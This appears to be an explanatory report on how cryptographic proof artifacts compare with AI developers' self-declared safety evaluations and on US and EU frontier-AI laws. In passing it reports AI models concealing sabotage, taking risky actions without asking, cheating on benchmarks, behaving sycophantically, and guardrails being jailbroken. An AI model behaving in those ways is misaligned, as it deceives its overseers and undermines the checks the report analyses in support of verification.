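# Cryptographic proof of pre-release AI safety evaluations compared with developers' own compliance statements

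## What it means to claim that a model was tested before release

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a test for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, such as helping someone break into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced models generally run these evaluations before release and publish a report on them, which most call a system card. Outsiders can rarely check the report because the company usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does) private, and often the test questions too. Researchers have therefore proposed proof artifacts, which are signed digital records of an evaluation that someone other than their maker can check. Whether such a record could replace the company's own statement depends on what the statement claims.

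When the developer Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it also published a report on the model of more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the model's honesty, its resistance to misuse, its capacity for sabotage and the help it might give to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Anthropic found that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and that it sometimes took risky actions without asking when it operated a computer. The company judged that these findings did not rule out release and, "informed by the testing", deployed the model under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of precautions from its own rulebook. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, is a more recent report of the same kind. Where the law requires it, a developer files a comparable report with a regulator.

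All of these are self-declared statements, in which a developer claims in a report, filing or system card that it carried out safety evaluations. The basic claim is that the developer tested this model before release and that the model passed.

### The seven parts of the claim

That short claim bundles together seven others. Most of them can be false while the rest are true.

- *Execution*: the developer ran the test. This is false if somebody wrote down a score without running anything.
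- *Identity*: the test ran on this model, with these test materials. This is false if the score came from a smaller sibling of the model, or from an easier set of questions.
- *Result*: the reported score follows from the model's answers. This is false if the grading software counted copied answers as correct ones.
- *Timing*: the test finished before release. This is false if staff ran it in the week after the launch.
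- *Deployment match*: the system that the public uses is the system that the developer evaluated. This is false if the developer took out a slow safety filter once the tests were over.
- *Completeness*: the developer disclosed all relevant runs, results and models. This is false if it ran the test five times and reported only the most reassuring run.
- *Adequacy*: the evaluation, correctly run, supports the safety conclusion that the developer draws from it. This is false if a multiple-choice biology quiz is the only ground for saying that a model cannot guide a novice through laboratory work.

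Outsiders sometimes have very little evidence that a developer ran the tests it claims to have run. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to critics that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI’s newest model, Grok 4*. According to the same article, Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards. The tests may have finished weeks before launch, but readers cannot work out the date of a test from the date of a document, so they have to trust the developer about timing too. A dishonest provider can also make up the model's outputs or the average score, as *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out, and nothing technical prevents this.

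Results can also be wrong without any dishonesty. About twelve days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0%, because better detection software had flagged three more cases of cheating by the model. In March it lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% for a similar reason. These corrections are tiny, and Anthropic listed them itself, but a cryptographic proof that the original grading software had run exactly as written would have certified the original, slightly wrong scores.

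The Opus 4.6 card also shows that a model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested. During training, a developer saves successive copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic writes that its evaluations refer to the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. It specifies that many of the dangerous-capability evaluations instead report whichever snapshot scored highest. This is a cautious choice, since it is more likely to overstate a danger than to hide it. But anyone who wants to know which weights produced a given score has to check test by test, and sometimes may not be able to find out.

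The difficulty grows after release because providers routinely change the configuration that users reach under a model's name. The configuration is the weights plus everything else that shapes the system's behaviour, such as hidden instructions (system prompts), filters, tools and sampling settings. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and the company rolled it back within four days. The public name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) draws on this episode to divide any safety claim into two parts: that some configuration had the property in question, and that later users reach that same configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed label they could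 find on the market, a "fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its responses. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, none of the names, including those containing a fixed date, pointed to a sufficiently stable configuration.

Better models tend to cost more to run, and South and colleagues note that this gives a provider a reason to advertise one model and serve another. Ordinary product work can also cause a mismatch without any such motive. Developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

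The best-known example of incomplete disclosure involves a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. One leading developer entered 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the top scorer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason why the public distrusts benchmarks. All 27 scores could have been genuine. A developer could select among safety tests in the same way, and a flawless proof of the published score would not reveal the selection.

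Adequacy is a different kind of question because it concerns what a true result means. Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2026 research post on test design that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's example of a test about suicide and self-harm that counts refusals as safe. A model that refuses every such conversation would do very well on the test but leave a person in crisis without help. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* complains more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results that often look strong, but they usually do not explain why those results indicate that a model is safe.

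Scher and Thiergart write that a self-reported evaluation provides "very little confidence on its own". This is probably too harsh for most system cards. They have in mind treaties between rival states, where each side must expect the other to cheat, whereas a company answers to courts and to its own staff. Even so, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which covers two later Anthropic models, concluded that the company had overstated how far outsiders could verify its card, and found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

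### Who does what

Five roles recur in any scheme for checking such claims. The *developer* builds and releases the model. The *evaluator* designs or runs the tests, and is often the developer itself. Anthropic, for example, ran all the Opus 4.6 evaluations in-house except those it credits to outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and new ideas about how to test a system, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with the companies, potential conflicts of interest and no uniform set of rules.

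The *issuer* is the party or machine whose key signs the proof artifact. Every proof artifact needs an issuer, but a system card does not. The *regulator* is the public body that receives the developer's statement and may have the power to test it. California's frontier AI law combines developers' statements with the power to test them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. The *user* is the person or business that relies on the released system and normally sees only its outputs.

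One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the developer is also the evaluator and the issuer, a signature adds no independent confirmation of the developer's claim, however strong the cryptography is.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. Real hash functions are far too long to work through on paper, but a toy version shows the idea. It gives each letter a number, from a = 1 to z = 26, and adds up the numbers for the letters in the file.

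Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card is a real example of a text that could be hashed and was later edited. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed one sentence about its promise to write reports on the risk of sabotage. The edit added one word, changing "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", which narrowed the range of models the sentence covers. Anthropic said it was restoring the wording of its original commitment.

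In the toy hash, "all" comes to 25, "future" to 91 and "models" to 68, so the original phrase has the hash 184. The word "frontier" adds 105, so the edited phrase has the hash 289.

A digital signature turns such a fingerprint into something that only one party could have produced. The signer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In RSA, a long-established method, the keys are exponents that share a common divisor called the modulus. Let the modulus be 323, the private key 29 and the public key 5. To sign the original phrase, the signer raises its hash to the power of the private key, divides by the modulus and keeps the remainder:

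184²⁹ mod 323 = 192

The number 192 is the signature, and the signer publishes it with the text. Any reader can now check it with the public key:

192⁵ mod 323 = 184

The reader also computes the hash of the received text and gets 184, which matches the value from the signature. If somebody inserts "frontier" into the text but leaves the signature alone, the text's hash becomes 289 while the signature still gives 184, so verification fails. The editor would need the private key to produce a signature that fits the new text.

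The toy example has two weaknesses that real systems fix. First, any rearrangement of the same letters has the same total, so "future all models" would pass as the original. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Second, anyone can factor 323 into 17 × 19 and work out the private key. A typical RSA modulus has more than 600 digits, too many for any known method to factor on today's computers.

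A hash also identifies which version of a document a citation refers to. An earlier file of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card has no list of changes, and a later file lists corrections up to 6 March. Both covers have the same title and the date "February 2026", so a citation by title and month could refer to either file.

A valid signature proves only that someone who held a particular private key signed these exact bytes. To link the key to a company, the reader needs a trustworthy record of whose key it is, and if a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures will also verify. The signature does not prove that the signed statement is true. A developer can sign the statement "no dangerous capabilities found" without having run a single test, and the signature will verify. The signature also does not prove when the developer signed, because the signer can write any date into the file.

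A developer's signature on its own system card establishes none of the seven parts, but it does stop the developer from quietly replacing the text later. The public knows about the "frontier" edit because Anthropic listed it. A regulator who had kept a signed copy of the first version could have spotted the edit without the list. To establish more, the issuer must also sign the hashes of the weights, the test materials and the results, and somebody must have grounds for believing that those files belong together.

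### The two meanings of attestation

One source of such grounds is a machine that records what it runs. Engineers call the resulting record an attestation. In law and accounting, an attestation is a person's written assurance, such as a form an executive signs stating that the company carried out its tests. This report calls that a self-declared statement, and from here on uses "attestation" only for a machine-signed report of what software or data a machine loaded or ran.

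In the usual arrangement, as Trask and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into a chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing over control to that layer. The chip then signs the collected hashes, called a measurement. The person checking this signed report compares its hashes with those of the software she expects. She also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

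*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. In addition to programs, the processor measures the model's weights, the prompt template and the scoring rubric, and an independent verifier compares the result with a public list of approved hashes. The design can easily be applied to safety evaluations, since a test also consists of a model, a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers.

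An attestation of this sort is better evidence of what ran than an executive's signature, because the chip computed the hashes from the files themselves, but it is no better evidence of whether what ran was any good. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove that a particular guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's behaviour for harm, ran before the agent gave its response. The developer runs the agent and the guardrail inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, and any user can verify the signed attestation. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could still deceive users with a genuine attestation by jailbreaking the guardrail, which means manipulating it into letting harmful behaviour through.

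## What developers must declare, and what stands behind the declaration

The laws that govern frontier AI rely mostly on the developer's own account of its tests. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, the European Union has a broader one, and the White House has instead made a voluntary agreement with six companies. The laws require developers to state broadly similar things, but they differ much more in who may check a statement and in the penalties for a false one.

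### What a developer has to state

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and legislators in the other two states borrowed much of its wording. The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have heavier duties. They must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and comply with it.

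The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A test of how a model talks to someone in a suicidal crisis therefore falls outside the act.

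A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. A system card containing this information is enough. Because the results must be published by release day, the act implies that the tests took place before release, though the developer doesn't have to give their dates. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, and doesn't have to mention testing.

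SB 53 names no specific tests. The developer writes a framework that determines which assessments take place, then summarises them in its report. A company that promised little in its framework would have little to report. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, as long as they describe the type of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how a late amendment brought it closer to California's law, for example by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold. The two laws also require the same basic contents in a transparency report, judging by the list in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state's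 House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's reporting duties almost word for word and adds an audit.

European law goes further because it requires the tests themselves. The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also keep a detailed description of its evaluation methods and results and give it to the European Commission on request.

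The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to send a model report, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and supplies its evaluation results, with randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can see what the model did in a test as well as how it scored. The developer draws the samples, so a dishonest one could still invent them. Signatories also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already proved safe or they have looked for an evaluator and failed to find one.

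### Which model the statement describes

A Californian transparency report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The list doesn't include the model's name, a version number or a hash. Developers do name their models, but they can change a system without changing its name.

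SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer could therefore change the system behind a name several times without reporting again, as long as each change stayed below its own threshold. This means SB 53 does little to establish identity and even less to establish deployment match.

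Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to addressing proof artifacts, but a table of invented scores would meet the format requirement as long as a program could parse it. The act doesn't require a hash of the weights or a digital signature. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, identifying the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. The statement doesn't have to identify the company's models, although the agency may prescribe further contents.

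The EU's Code of Practice is the only one of these texts that mentions a hash. On the documentation form that accompanies its transparency chapter, developers give the model's name and, where available, evidence of its authenticity, such as a secure hash if they distribute the model's files or a web address if they offer it as an online service. Most of the leading models are online services, so a web address is enough for them, but it shows only where users reach the model, not which weights are running there. The form also doesn't link the hash to the evaluation results in the separate safety report.

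None of these laws forbids cryptographic evidence, and SB 53 and the Illinois act both encourage disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer could therefore already attach a cryptographic proof to its report, but that does not mean the proof would satisfy the legal duty.

### Who can check the statement

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General challenge a developer's statement in court, but it gives no agency a right to examine the model, see its weights or repeat its evaluations. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators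 dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

Incidents are a later and rougher check on a developer's statement, since serious harm caused by a model may show that the statement was wrong. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois audit is the most substantial check in the three states. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer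 can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That fairly describes who does the checking, but "verification" may suggest more than the act requires. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. The same section of the act bans false statements, so the auditor can hardly avoid asking whether the published results were true. However, the act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any evaluation or confirm which weights produced a score. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, which is a person's written assurance. This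 makes a second party answerable for the claim, which is a real gain, but readers still can't check the claim against the files.

Yearly audits also leave a gap, because a developer may release a model and replace it before the next audit begins. The auditor then depends on whatever records the developer kept. The audit would be much easier if the developer's staff had hashed the weights, test materials and results on the day of the test, but the act doesn't require this.

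If so much depends on audits, someone has to decide who counts as an auditor. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Rules of this type regulate auditors and do not change the developer's own statement. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan congressional discussion draft under which the federal government would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders officials to study whether such a system could work.

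New York does not require audits, but it has a new office that can make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could perhaps specify, without a new statute, how a developer must identify the model it tested.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. An official with this access could rerun a test and compare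 the scores, which no Californian official has a right to do under SB 53. The official would still need to establish that the model behind the API is the one the developer tested before release.

American federal policy depends on developers' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

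Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty or government certification and puts no federal agency in charge. It also sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

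### What a false statement costs

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements about risk but face no civil penalty under the act, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

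The maximum penalties in California and New York were once much higher. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. A late amendment in New York cut the maximums by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois set the same maximums as New York. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's act has no explicit bar.

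The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest but careless answer can lead to a fine. A large developer has much more to fear from this fine than from any of the American penalties.

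| Regime | What the developer states about its tests | Who can check | Maximum penalty | How closely the text identifies the model | Cryptographic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Methods and results on request; signatories also send a model report | Commission, its appointed experts, external evaluators | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Name, plus a hash or web address where available | Accepts a hash; does not require one |
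| California SB 53 | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation | Release date and general description | Ignores it |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Public transparency report, modelled on California's | Attorney General; a new state office makes rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Release date and general description | Ignores it |
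| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California, in machine-readable form | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Release date and general description | Ignores it, though it mentions "verification" |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No set statement | External auditor whom the company chooses | None | Not at all | Ignores it |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

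The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, which serves as its frontier AI framework under the act, that rating can trigger special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

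OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. The company said that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant.

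Critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have either admitted it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) begins by praising the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This may well fall short of what the company means by long-range autonomy, but it suggests that whether a model counts as having it depends heavily on where OpenAI sets the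 threshold.

SB 53's good-faith exemption may not protect OpenAI, because it covers only statements. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a separate violation, which has no such exemption. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's case therefore depends on whether the wording in force in February already meant what the company says it meant. California's Attorney General could take that question to court, but his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

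The two sides in this dispute disagreed about what a promise meant and whether the proxy evaluations could support OpenAI's conclusion, which is a question of adequacy. Nobody claimed that OpenAI had invented a score or tested the wrong model, so a flawless proof artifact for every proxy evaluation would have confirmed only facts that both sides already accepted.

### The case for statements

In the Codex affair, outsiders could object within days because OpenAI had published both its framework and its reasons for holding back the safeguards, and they could compare the two. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained to Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and communicate honestly about it. He is right that the floor is low, but a company that has to explain itself in public gives its critics specific statements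 to challenge.

Compliance statements also require few resources. The largest developers were already writing system cards before any law required them, and California accepts those cards as they are. A regulator can start with a website and a few lawyers. Nobody needs special hardware, and developers don't have to show outsiders their weights or test questions.

A statement can also cover judgement. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to release a model. A chip can sign a report of which program it ran on which files, but the company can be held accountable for deciding that a given level of risk was acceptable, and can be sued if it lied. The ban on *misleading* statements may also catch a developer that published only its most reassuring run, since a proof of that run would not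 reveal that others were left out.

A commenter on the essay *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that such a ban makes it safest for a company to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, but it has less force for the transparency report, because a large developer has to publish its results there and the good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes. Still, the act requires only summaries, and a cautious lawyer may well advise a company to keep them short.

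Enforcement depends on someone discovering a false statement, and because outsiders cannot see the weights or the test logs, the person most likely to expose one is an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation, such as dismissal, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

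California's law contains both the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as Illinois improvements on it. The firm also notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. A false statement about a test is therefore less likely to be discovered there, unless another law protects the employee who knows about it.

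## What binding to exact content guarantees, and where it stops

A system card names the model that a developer tested, but no current law requires the developer to identify the exact files behind that name. A proof artifact can identify them if the issuer includes their hashes in what it signs, which is called content binding. Content binding fixes which files a record describes, but it does much less to establish deployment match, because the system that people use after release is rarely a fixed set of files.

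### What the issuer signs

Suppose an evaluation involves five files: the weights W, the configuration C, the test code T, the test data D and the result R. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let ‖ stand for joining two strings end to end. The issuer computes

m = H(W) ‖ H(C) ‖ H(T) ‖ H(D) ‖ H(R)

and signs it with its private key sk:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

The proof artifact consists of m and σ. A verifier uses the issuer's public key to confirm that σ is a valid signature on m. She then hashes whichever files she has and compares each hash with the matching part of m. A regulator with access to the weights but not the test questions can still confirm that the weights match the record.

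One signature has to cover all five hashes. If the issuer signed each hash separately, a developer could pair the signed hash of its newest weights with the signed hash of a reassuring result from an older model, and both signatures would verify. A joint signature prevents this, but the value of the record still depends on who signed it and what that party saw.

The guarantee that no second file fits the record rests on *collision resistance*, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. This must hold even against someone who creates both files. Otherwise a dishonest developer could prepare a safe model and a dangerous one with the same hash, submit the safe one for evaluation and release the other. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸, far more than all the world's computers could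 make.

A developer also wants to publish the record without revealing the files. That depends on *preimage resistance*, which means that nobody who has only the hash can feasibly find a file that produces it. Brute force would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for SHA-256.

A hash function can lose collision resistance but keep preimage resistance. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Nobody is known to have recovered a file from its SHA-1 hash except by guessing the file. An issuer that still used SHA-1 would therefore keep a developer's files secret but could not rule out a second file with the same hash.

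### Why guessable files need a salt

Preimage resistance doesn't protect a file that somebody can guess. If the result file contains only a percentage with one decimal place, a competitor can hash all 1,001 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matches the published hash. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a protocol for signing the requests and answers that pass through a model's API, and warns that an observer could recover short, predictable requests in the same way.

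The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds before hashing. The record then contains H(s ‖ R) instead of H(R). A competitor would have to guess s as well as R, which is infeasible if s has 256 random bits. The developer keeps s secret and hands it over with the file when it wants someone to check the result. It can't substitute a different salt and file later, because that would require finding a hash collision.

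System prompts and multiple-choice questions are often guessable too, so each needs its own salt. Weights are probably better hashed without a salt, because nobody can guess hundreds of gigabytes of numbers, and an unsalted hash lets a regulator see at once that two records concern the same model. The exception is a model whose weights are already public, since anyone could hash the public file and recognise it in the record.

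### Disclosing one question out of thousands

A regulator may want to see a few of the test questions, while the developer wants to keep most of them secret so they don't end up in the training data of future models. If D is a single file, the regulator has to see all of it to compute H(D). A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each question separately and combining the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

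A toy version has four questions, whose hashes are 12, 50, 30 and 81. It combines a left hash L with a right hash R by dividing 3L + 5R by 97 and keeping the remainder. A real tree would hash the two values together.

- Questions 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 5 × 50 = 286, which leaves 92
- Questions 3 and 4: 3 × 30 + 5 × 81 = 495, which leaves 10
- Root: 3 × 92 + 5 × 10 = 326, which leaves 35

The issuer signs the root, 35, in place of H(D). Later the regulator asks to see question 2. The developer gives her the question, its salt, the hash of question 1 (12) and the combined hash of questions 3 and 4 (10). She hashes question 2 with its salt and gets 50, combines that with 12 to get 92, and combines 92 with 10 to get 35. This matches the signed root, so question 2 was in the test.

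If the developer had shown her a milder question with the hash 55, she would have calculated 20 and then 13, and the mismatch would have exposed the swap. She also learns the hash of question 1 during the check, so every question needs a salt.

Doubling the number of questions adds only one hash to this proof. For 10,000 questions, the developer would have to send 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. The tree has little advantage over a plain list for a record of five files, but it becomes useful for long test sets and for the thousands of answers a model gives. Some proof systems also use it to let a verifier challenge randomly chosen steps of a computation.

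### One model after three changes

Suppose a developer tests a model with a weights file, a system prompt telling it to refuse requests about dangerous pathogens, and a filter that screens its answers. The model passes, and the issuer signs the record. Before release, the developer makes three changes.

If engineers quantize the weights after the evaluation, they store each number less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights take up. The new file has a different hash, so it no longer matches the evaluation record. The mismatch doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous, or whether its behaviour has changed at all. Quantizing doesn't always cause a mismatch, because some serving software reads the original file and reduces the precision as it loads. The stored file then keeps its hash, although the numbers in the chip's memory are different.

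Engineers also edit the system prompt, and a record that covers only the weights still matches after any such edit. If the record includes the prompt, every edit breaks the match, so no one can tell from the mismatch alone whether the engineers corrected a comma or deleted the instruction about pathogens.

Finally, they switch off the filter because it slows down the answers. A weights-only record still matches, and so does one that includes the filter's program, since the program is still on the disk. To detect this change, the issuer would have had to hash the setting that turns the filter on.

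| Change after the test | Record covers weights only | Record also covers prompt and filter program | Record also covers serving settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantize the stored weights | No match | No match | No match |
| Quantize the weights while loading | Match | Match | No match |
| Delete a safety instruction from the prompt | Match | No match | No match |
| Correct a comma in the prompt | Match | No match | No match |
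| Switch off the filter | Match | Match | No match |
| Save the same weights in another file format | No match | No match | No match |

Even a harmless change therefore breaks a hash match, while a change to anything the issuer left out of the record goes undetected. Adding more files to the record catches more changes, but it also lets more harmless changes break the match. Ristea and Mavroudis also count retrieval components, misuse classifiers, serving code, hardware and routing as parts of a configuration. A record that covered all of these would probably stop matching very soon after release.

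Engineers can remove some of the strictness. Guan's protocol converts JSON, a common text format for settings, into a standard form before hashing, so extra spaces, field order and the difference between "1" and "1.0" don't affect the hash. It can also bind the absence of a field, which prevents software between the user and the model from secretly adding a setting. An issuer could use the same method to record that a model had no system prompt during a test. But no standard form can distinguish a harmless prompt edit from a dangerous one, because the difference depends on how the model responds.

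### A signed trail from test to deployment

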